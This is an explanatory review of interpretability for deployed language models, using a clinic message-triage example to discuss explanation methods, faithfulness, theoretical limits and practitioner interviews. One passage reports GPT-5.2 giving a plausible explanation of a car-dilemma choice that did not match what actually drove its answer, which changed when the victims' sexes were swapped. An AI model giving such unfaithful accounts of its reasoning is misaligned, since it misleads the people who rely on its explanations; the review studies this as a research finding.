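# Interpretability of deployed language models for users and developers

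## What users and developers need to know about a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training on a very large amount of text. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The process does not record a reason for the answer. Because picking a token often involves chance, the same question can get different answers.

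People rarely use a language model by itself; they usually use an application that combines it with other software. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, point out that the company behind an application often didn't train the model and may have access to it only through an API, a programming interface that accepts and returns text. The application's developer can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the input, and filters screen inputs and outputs. A strange answer may therefore come from an outdated document or a badly worded prompt, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

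A provider can also change the model it serves without outsiders knowing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes among the reasons, and notes that providers often give no notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from 10 providers over more than four months. It concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, for open models as well as closed ones. Some of the detections could be wrong, because the method infers a change from a shift in the probabilities an endpoint returns, and outsiders have no record of actual changes to check against. When a provider does change a model without notice, the model described in its compliance documents may not be the one answering users, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

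### The clinic's inbox

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent ones, which nurses answer at once, and routine ones, which they answer within a day or two. In the old messages the model learned from, patients who asked for a prescription refill rarely had anything else wrong, so the model learned to mark any message that mentions a refill as routine. This usually does no harm. But when a patient writes, "Could I get a refill of my inhaler? I've been short of breath since last night," the model marks the message as routine, and a nurse might not answer it for a day or two.

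Real models have similar faults. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote clinical cases to change the patient's gender or tone while keeping the medical content. They asked five models and ten physicians whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or referral. They counted the physicians' majority verdict on the original cases as the right answer. GPT-4o, the best of the five models, scored 91.7% on the original cases, and the physicians scored 90.5%. GPT-4o's score fell by about 10 points when the patient wrote more colourfully.

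To check whether the rewriting had changed something medically important, Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. All five models were more than a year old when the study came out, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. A nurse also can't use accuracy figures to identify which phrase caused a model to misclassify a particular message.

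### Who can see and change what

What someone can do about the refill rule depends on where they stand.

| Role | In the clinic | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The nurse working through the inbox | The message and its label | Whether to act on the label |
| Application developer | The software firm that sells the sorting tool | Prompts, retrieved documents, logs of inputs and outputs | Prompts, retrieval, filters, choice of model; usually not the weights |
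| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Weights, training data, internal activity | The model itself |
| Domain expert | A physician whom the firm consults | Whether a label is medically right | Nothing directly; supplies labels, test cases and corrections |

The roles overlap. Liao and Vaughan describe a writer who experiments with a model to learn which writing tasks it suits, and is thus both user and developer. The nurse is a user who also knows a good deal of medicine. Domain experts can do more than check answers. In the team studied in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching specialists supplied example conversations and helped write the criteria for judging the product. Some people with a stake have no role in the table. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes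 "indirect stakeholders" among the people a design should consider, and the breathless patient, who never sees the label, is surely one.

People need different explanations of a model depending on their role. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) suggest that engineers who deploy a model need explanations of its errors, clinicians need explanations in terms of clinical features, and end users need a short rationale in ordinary language. But most methods for looking inside a model require its weights, which a nurse using the model doesn't have and a software firm deploying it usually doesn't either. In *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) studied 71 people in such roles and advise establishing who needs information, what they need and why.

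### Understanding, predicting, correcting

Someone who finds the inhaler message in the routine pile might want to know why it went there, what the model will do with the next message, or how to stop this happening again. These are separate questions, and answering each one requires different evidence.

To explain why the model labeled a message as not urgent, we need to understand the computation behind that one output. A nurse who rereads the message can think of several plausible reasons, but they may not be why the model chose the label. A better test is to delete the sentence about the refill and run the model again. If the label changes to urgent, that sentence made the difference, at least for this message.

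Evaluators can measure how well a person predicts the model by asking them to guess its labels for new messages and counting how many guesses match. A person can do quite well without understanding the model, for example if they are a receptionist who has noticed that refill requests always end up in the routine pile. Understanding one case also doesn't guarantee that a person can predict the next, because the deletion experiment doesn't show whether "I've run out of my tablets" triggers the same rule.

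Correcting a model requires comparing its outputs before and after the change, on far more messages than the ones that went wrong. Suppose the software firm adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to take refill requests seriously. The model now marks the inhaler message as urgent, but it may also mark two hundred ordinary refill requests as urgent, so the nurses reach the patient with chest pain an hour later. This fix lacks what Orgad and colleagues call specificity, which means that a change should alter its target and leave unrelated behaviour alone. A provider's own updates can fail in the same way. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses "negative flips", where a newer version performs better overall but worse on particular tasks, which a developer who checks only average performance will miss.

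### Forms of explanation

Researchers have developed several forms of explanation. For the inhaler message they might look like this:

- A highlight explanation, or feature attribution, scores how much each input word counted towards the output. "Refill" gets 0.8, "breath" gets 0.1 and the other words get almost nothing.
- A self-explanation is the model's own account, in words, of why it answered as it did: "I marked this as routine because the patient wants more of a medicine they already take."
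- A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer: "The patient uses an inhaler. They want a refill. The pharmacy desk handles refills. So this is routine."
- A concept explanation works with units of meaning that people recognise, each tied to a variable inside the model: "medication request, high; breathing trouble, low". In a concept bottleneck, the model has to express its internal state in such named concepts before it computes the output.
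- Similar training examples show where the behaviour may have come from, in this case four old refill requests that all carry the label "routine".

Highlights are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning they are computed for a model that was not trained to provide them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to score each word's importance. One deletes or masks each word and measures how much the output changes. Another uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the language model on inputs similar to the one being explained, and SHAP averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Scores for single words miss effects that depend on two words together. In Sun's example, a model checks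 a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence, and the important feature is that "Rodney" occurs in both. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

An explanation written after the answer cannot influence it, but a chain of thought can because the model writes it first. In Sun's notation, where *x* is the input, *r* the reasoning and *y* the answer, the model draws *r* from p(*r* | *x*) and then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). The answer can therefore depend on the reasoning, but it can also depend directly on the input. The model may get to "routine" from the word "refill" alone, whatever the reasoning contains.

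Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that tracing an output to its training examples requires access to the training data, which outsiders often lack.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that researchers often confused the two, which they considered dangerous. For example, a judge might read a convincing explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take it for the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who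 could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies and so loses some information.

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, usually compared with and without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract the accuracy without the explanation from the accuracy with it, then divide by the room there was for improvement:

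normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a nurse correctly predicts 70% of the clinic model's labels unaided and 85% with explanations, she has gained 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, a normalised gain of 0.5. A negative value means the explanations made her predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues test counterfactual simulatability, in which the predictor sees the model's answer and explanation for one input, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of that input.

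An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. "Routine, because the message mentions a refill" is faithful and would help the nurse predict the model's labels, but she would find it absurd with a breathless patient in front of her. "Routine, because the symptoms are mild" sounds sensible but is false, and it would lead her to wrongly expect the model to label a refill request urgent if it described severe symptoms. A printout of every multiplication the model performed would be as faithful as an explanation can be, but no human could predict anything from it.

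Another explanation, "routine, because the patient takes long-term medication", gives the wrong cause, but it still improves the nurse's predictions because patients on long-term medication send most of the refill requests. The normalised gain, which Mayne and colleagues propose as a measure of faithfulness, therefore needs some care. If the test includes enough messages from these patients that don't mention a refill, the false explanation starts to lead to wrong predictions. Mayne and colleagues themselves stress that the choice of changed inputs determines whether the test is valid. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) more modestly uses simulatability to measure how useful an explanation is.

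Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it carries straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to carry straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The explanation was plausible, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

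A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights always misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### Which explanations researchers study

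Researchers in different fields favour different kinds of explanation. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2025) retrieved 14,676 papers and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to classify them from their titles and abstracts. They kept 2,009 papers on interpreting models of text, from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 1,495 came from natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models, and 514 from other fields such as medicine, neuroscience and the social sciences. The main kinds of explanation divide between NLP and the other fields as follows.

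| Kind of explanation | NLP | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, apart from LIME and SHAP | 491 (32.8%) | 200 (39.0%) |
| LIME and SHAP | 65 (4.3%) | 49 (9.6%) |
| Explanations in words, including chain of thought | 222 (14.8%) | 77 (15.0%) |
| Mechanistic (what neurons, layers and circuits do) | 167 (11.2%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| Probing (what information internal states contain) | 168 (11.2%) | 32 (6.2%) |

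The mechanistic row has only nine papers from outside NLP in a decade. Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about their internals. They also offer another possible reason, which is that LIME and SHAP come as well-documented software that anyone can install. We can't tell from the counts which reason explains the pattern. A hospital researcher with only API access couldn't do mechanistic work even if she cared about a model's internals.

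Explanations in words have become more common with large language models. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used these models, such explanations made up 30.8% in NLP and 48.7% in other fields, compared with 10.9% and 6.2% among papers that did not. Getting one takes only one more line in a prompt, which probably accounts for much of the rise. Calderon and Reichart find the rise concerning because researchers still dispute how reliable these explanations are.

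Fields also differ over whether to explain single outputs or the model's general behaviour. In healthcare, 66.5% of the papers explained single outputs, compared with 25.0% in neuroscience. This fits what their readers want, since doctors make decisions about individual patients, while neuroscientists look for general patterns.

These figures are reliable enough to show large differences but not small ones. When one of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand, the language model had correctly labelled the kind of explanation in 92% of cases, and whether it concerned a single output or general behaviour in 81%. Medical researchers who publish on interpretability are also only a rough proxy for a nurse working through her inbox. Calderon and Reichart think that a few concepts would help people like her understand a model's handling of a long text better than a score for every word. About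 2% of the papers studied concept-based explanations.

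## Theoretical limits on explaining a large model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with about 8 billion parameters (weights). Someone who read one parameter a second, nonstop, would need about 250 years to finish and would learn little, because a single parameter means almost nothing without the others.

Testing every input is even less practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of 20 tokens, roughly the length of the message about the inhaler. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, a computer that checked a trillion of those a second would need more than 10²⁴ years.

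People have to rely on samples and summaries to explain a large model. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which no test can, but it holds only under its assumptions.

### Short explanations of complex models

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function *f* that turns each input into an output. An explanation is a second function *g* that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to understand. "Routine if the message mentions a refill, otherwise urgent" is an explanation of this kind, since anyone can apply it to a new message and get a label. Rao measures complexity by K(*f*), the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is then:

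if K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*, there is at least one input *x* for which *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose *g* gave the same output as *f* on every input. Then the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is impossible.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how often the explanation fails. The refill rule might be wrong about one message in 10⁹⁴ or about half of them. A large number of parameters doesn't prove that a model is complex in this sense either, because a very short program can produce a very long output (for example, by printing "01" a million times). No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the software firm can't find out how complex its sorting model is. Rao's *f*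 also gives one fixed output for each input, while a language model usually picks its tokens partly by chance.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, allow for chance. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Write Q(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to the right answer *y* on input *x*, and C(*y* | *x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Leaving out some smaller terms, they prove that on average

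−log Q(*y* | *x*) + length of the explanation ≥ C(*y* | *x*)

The inequality holds because an explanation can help to compress the answer. If the explanation gives the probability of every output, a standard code can pick out the right one in about −log Q(*y* | *x*) bits. The explanation and the code together make a program that produces *y* from *x*, and this can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The first term is small when the model is good, because a good model gives the right answer a high probability. So if the right answers are complex, a completely faithful explanation of a good model has to be long.

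Suzuki and Wang conclude that if a model performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both understandable to people and completely faithful. They advise giving up complete faithfulness. The limit doesn't apply in a simple environment. For example, if the right output is always a copy of the input, a perfect model has a one-line explanation. They can't calculate how complex ordinary language is, but they think it is complex enough for the limit to apply, since programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived.

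The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can always produce an answer by storing it, so C(*y* | *x*) is never much more than the length of the answer, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. For a one-word label such as "routine", it rules out almost no explanations. For a 300-word letter, it might require an explanation of 300 words, which people can read. It matters more for image generators, whose outputs contain millions of numbers. The proof doesn't establish that a completely faithful explanation of a language model has to be enormous, although that may well be true.

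Both results also allow partial explanations. Rao shows that an explanation that only has to hold near one input can be at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the whole model with the same complexity. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

### What highlights leave undetermined

Highlight explanations are partial because they cover only one input and give a single score to each feature, such as a word in a text or the heart rate column in a table. A natural use of the scores is to guess how the model's output would change if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some popular methods, such guesses can be no better than a coin toss.

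The theorem applies to methods with two properties. Both involve a baseline, which is one or more inputs used for comparison, such as the training data.

- A method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to the model's output on this input minus its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if it respects models that are simple sums. When *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ), the score for feature *j* has to be the one it would get if *f*ⱼ were the whole model.

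SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose a model computes an urgency score from heart rate alone. It gives 0.6 to a patient whose heart rate is 110, and its average over the baseline patients is 0.4. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. This doesn't show whether a faster heartbeat would raise the score, because the attribution would be +0.2 whether the score was rising or falling at 110. If the baseline average were 0.6, the attribution would be zero, even if the score changed steeply at 110. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

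The full theorem covers models with many features. Someone sees a feature's attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let specificity be the chance of a correct verdict when the first is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

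and a coin toss already achieves exactly 1. The proof works by keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing it further away. This shifts the average over the baseline, and with it the attribution, to any value we like. So a model whose output rises and another whose output falls can have the same attribution.

The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values, that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the ones constructed in the proof. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. But a word that is either present or deleted has only two values, so the proof doesn't directly cover the simplest explanations that highlight words in a text.

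Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their worst-case theorem can't rule out that training never produces such awkward models. But they show that even in a family of simple curves, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution is misleading for between a quarter and a half of the curves. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were usually close to guessing.

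They propose instead changing the input and running the model again. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Deleting the sentence about the refill and running the clinic's model again is an easy test of the same sort, but it shows only whether removing that sentence changes the output.

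In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask a broader question about models of tabular data. A user's background knowledge limits which functions the model could be. Seeing a prediction rules out some of these, and seeing an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on other inputs.

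For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant, "You would have got the loan with an income of £40,000." If the model's output can change arbitrarily fast, this explanation applies only to an income of exactly £40,000, though the applicant will probably assume that £41,000 would also be enough. If the lender also gives the model's score at £40,000 and guarantees a limit on how fast the score can change, the applicant can draw conclusions about nearby incomes.

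Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients on differentiable functions and for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth. These explanations become informative only if the user knows the model is simple enough, such as a shallow decision tree. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a sufficiently flexible function can match each of them in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. This standard is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone who has seen 500 explanations may still make good guesses. Günther and colleagues leave that case, and language models, to later research.

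### Equally accurate models that work differently

Even a good explanation of one model may not hold for another. Suppose the software firm trains two sorting models on the clinic's old messages. One learns to mark messages containing the word "refill" as routine, and the other learns to mark messages that name a medicine as routine. The word "refill" and the name of a medicine nearly always appear together in the old messages, so both models score equally well. But when a patient writes, "The salbutamol isn't helping," only the second model marks the message as routine.

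Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) credits the name to Leo Breiman, who used it in 2001. *Position* (2026) gives the usual definition. If R(*h*) is the average error of a model *h*, the Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class for which

R(*h*) ≤ lowest possible R in the class + ε

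where ε is a small tolerance. Models in this set may behave differently on new kinds of data, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. According to *A 6 or a 9?* (2025), it can be enough to change the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the chance elements of training. Madsen and colleagues add that two equally accurate models can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. They work for Guide Labs, which develops models with built-in explanations, so they have an interest in stressing this weakness of the alternatives.

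Some findings do carry over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared four small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random seeds. He looked for attention heads (components that draw information from other tokens) that attend mainly to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in every model, but their position in the network varied more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the smallest of these models. Versions trained from different seeds learned to interpret ambiguous words along much the same course, but the important heads were in different layers.

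A general finding, such as "models of this kind develop a head that looks one token back", may therefore hold for a model's successor even when a specific one, such as "the head is in layer 3", does not. Comparisons between seeds are an easy case, because the models shared an architecture and training data, and a provider's next model may differ in both.

Even a single network can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to go through every candidate explanation.

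In one study, researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched a neural network for neurons that represented each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the state of those neurons and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network. The researchers then looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found many, and a single part often had several valid interpretations.

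Nobody can repeat this exhaustive search on a large language model, so we don't know how common the problem is there. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it, which several explanations might do equally well. The problem matters more to someone who wants to know how the model really reached its answer.

Providers can replace a model without notice, so an explanation that a software firm checked in March may be wrong for the model it uses in April, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

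### Interpretability for a limited user

The impossibility results ask a lot of an explanation. Another approach is to start from what a particular person needs and can cope with. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability relative to a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three premises:

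1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means. If the clinic's model has a concept called "breathing trouble", its value should go up when a nurse would say that the breathing trouble is worse.
2. The concepts determine the output. If two messages have the same values for every concept, they get the same label, whatever words the patients used.
3. The model combines the concepts in a way that the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if every condition is clear.

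Barbiero and colleagues argue that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models, and they have built language models to support this. Their claim doesn't contradict Suzuki and Wang's, because the two concern different things. Barbiero and colleagues' premises limit how a model gets from concepts to an output. The step from text to concepts can be as complicated as accuracy requires, provided that the concepts keep their meaning. A nurse could then follow the step from concepts to output without a complete explanation of the model.

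Much depends on the first premise, which has to hold for every message, but the firm can check only a sample. If the value for "breathing trouble" drops whenever a message mentions a refill, the nurse sees a sensible rule applied to an incorrect value.

Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for "ante-hoc" interpretability. A model is interpretable in this sense if it is understandable by design, without a separate explanation. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of questions, is transparent because anyone can inspect every question. But a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million endings, too many for anyone to take in. A short formula can be just as hard to understand if its inputs are numbers that mean nothing to the reader.

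People can also misread a transparent model. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the top question as the most important, though it may not be. Barbiero and colleagues' third premise excludes trees that are too large, but people can make this mistake with a small tree too.

One advantage of large transparent models is that they allow short explanations of single cases. In the 20-level tree, a case passes through at most 20 questions, and a program can print just those. This explanation is completely faithful for that case, though it leaves out nearly everything the tree does in other cases. Whether it helps depends on the reader. An engineer may find 20 questions about blood chemistry easy to trace but impossible to judge, while a physician may be able to judge them but have difficulty tracing them. Barbiero and colleagues allow for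 different users by letting the premises vary, but someone still has to find out what a given nurse understands.

### When a partial explanation is enough

Most explanations of a large model will be incomplete, and the theorems don't establish which omissions matter. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as a minimum requirement and leave open how much information a particular task needs. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error, but which one matters depends on what the explanation is for.

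Suppose the refill rule correctly predicts 99 out of 100 labels in the clinic's inbox. That is accurate enough for a manager who wants to know how many messages will reach the urgent pile tomorrow. Whether it is safe for a nurse to use depends on which labels it gets wrong. She can probably tolerate mistakes scattered among harmless questions about opening hours. But if the mistakes are mostly messages from breathless patients that the rule wrongly leads her to expect in the urgent pile, the rule is dangerous, even though its average accuracy is the same. To find out, the clinic would have to examine the mistakes and compare how many urgent messages its nurses miss with and without the explanation.

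## What developers and users say in interviews and surveys

Researchers can ask people what they need to know about a model. In an interview, a developer can describe what she tried, where she got stuck and what she did instead, and she is usually the best source for this. But she can't report mistakes she never noticed, and she can't say whether an explanation would have helped her, because nobody compared her work with and without one.

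### Why explanation tools disappointed developers

Data scientists were trying out LIME and SHAP well before chatbots became common. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people, most of them data scientists, from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. The interviewees' models assessed loan applications, for example, or predicted which hospital patients were likely to die.

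Those who had tried LIME and SHAP were often uneasy about them. One, who worked in finance, said that LIME gave him very different results each time he ran it. Some variation is unavoidable because LIME tests randomly altered versions of the input. SHAP's results were consistent, but he didn't think that was necessarily enough. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem supports his caution, because a SHAP score can be perfectly stable and still not show whether the output rises or falls with the feature.

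Other obstacles were more mundane. Interviewees complained that research tools weren't robust, didn't fit into their companies' software and couldn't cope with large datasets.

A data scientist who built models for intensive care said that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features. They wanted to see the five things they always look at, preferably things they could act on. Another interviewee found that guarantees reassured her users, such as a guarantee that a higher grade average would never lower an applicant's score. This explains little about how the model works, but it applies to every applicant, unlike an explanation of a single decision. Hong and colleagues mostly interviewed people who build models, though, so their evidence about what doctors and other users want is second-hand.

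Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical. They struggled to formulate the problem they wanted to investigate, depended on colleagues to investigate it, and had no standard way of doing so across teams. The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. *From Discovery to Adoption* describes even the self-declared experts among them as "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching while they work. If that is right, a better explanation method wouldn't have been enough to get these teams to use it.

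Developers were still dissatisfied with explanation methods in 2024. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024. Its participant list shows ten from industry and five academics, but its discussion of limitations counts nine and six. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME. Most wanted to justify a model's outputs to clients or users, and several wanted to debug the model. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used weren't sufficient for their goals.

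Developers said that computing an explanation could take so much time and memory that it made a product too slow, and that the usual methods weren't feasible for the largest models. They also said there was no agreed way to check whether an explanation was right. Clients didn't always understand explanations that made sense to developers, and developers could struggle with explanations that required knowledge of the subject, such as when an engineer had to interpret an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text.

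Eleven of 15 interviewees is a large share, but the sample is small, and the researchers had to contact 94 experts to recruit it. Satisfaction is also a poor test of faithfulness, since the four satisfied interviewees may only have found their explanations plausible. Most of the models that interviewees described sorted texts into categories, as the clinic's does, so their experience may not apply to chatbots.

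### Legal duties to explain

Some developers need explanations because the law requires them. An interviewee at a bank told Hong and colleagues that staff had to be able to justify refusing a customer a loan. Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed found it hard to work out what the EU's AI Act requires of them.

In the European Union, the main duty now in force comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that the company has to explain how it actually used the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough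 to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The clinic's sorting tool may fall outside this duty because a nurse eventually reads every message.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to tell developers who build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. This duty doesn't extend to explaining particular answers. The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and lending. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and people can ask what part such a system played in a decision that seriously affects them. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

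### The results-actionability gap

One of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed said the "grueling part" of the job was figuring out whether a fault lay in the model or in the software that fed it data. An application built on a language model has more places where a fault could lie.

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate applications built on language models. Most were application developers. The products included a tool for analysing legal documents, a system that writes up clinical conversations and a chatbot that supports training.

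Nearly all of the 19 collected evidence about quality. Seventeen gathered user feedback, 15 worked with domain experts and 13 ran automated tests. But 17 also described having evaluation results that they couldn't turn into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

Test results are sometimes too vague to show developers what to change. A small team tested its training chatbot with a range of people, and a young Black woman told them it seemed patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and took her seriously, but they didn't know whether to change the tone the prompt asked for, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the whole course of the conversation.

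A precise result can be just as unhelpful. One designer pointed out that a team can't use a score of 4.6 out of ten to decide what to do next if nobody knows what caused it. A researcher at a company that makes case management software had persuaded her colleagues to measure groundedness, which is whether the retrieved documents support an answer. They chose it mainly because it was the measure they objected to least. When she asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

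At the clinic, the software firm might test its sorting tool on 200 old messages and find that it marks 12 urgent ones as routine. The firm couldn't tell the cause from that count alone. The prompt may define "urgent" too narrowly. The tool may have retrieved an outdated guideline that classifies all refill requests as routine. Or the model may have learned the refill rule in training, in which case the firm can't remove it and has to work around it.

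The firm can investigate by rerunning the 12 messages without the guideline, then with a different definition of "urgent", then with another model. If removing the guideline corrects ten of the labels, the firm can start with the guideline. But a data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that the cause may be a combination of six components, and that finding it takes a separate set of tests.

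These teams mainly described needing to know which part of the application to change. A highlight explanation might show that the word "refill" counted heavily towards "routine", but this would be equally true whether the rule came from the guideline or from training. The teams can learn some of what they need by comparing versions of the application, without looking inside the model. The interviews therefore don't establish that they need better explanations of their models.

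The figure of 17 out of 19 comes from people recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, who may already have cared about evaluation. The researchers relied on what these people said they did and didn't watch them work. The products have also changed since. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) notes that interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, often with other software. More steps probably make it harder to find the one that went wrong.

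### Testing at Microsoft

Developers with far more resources report similar trouble. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on language-model features at Microsoft, then emailed a survey to 12,878 Microsoft employees. They received 332 responses, 182 of which covered language models. The response rate was low partly because they emailed anyone who had contributed to a code repository that used a language model, including people who never worked on the language-model code.

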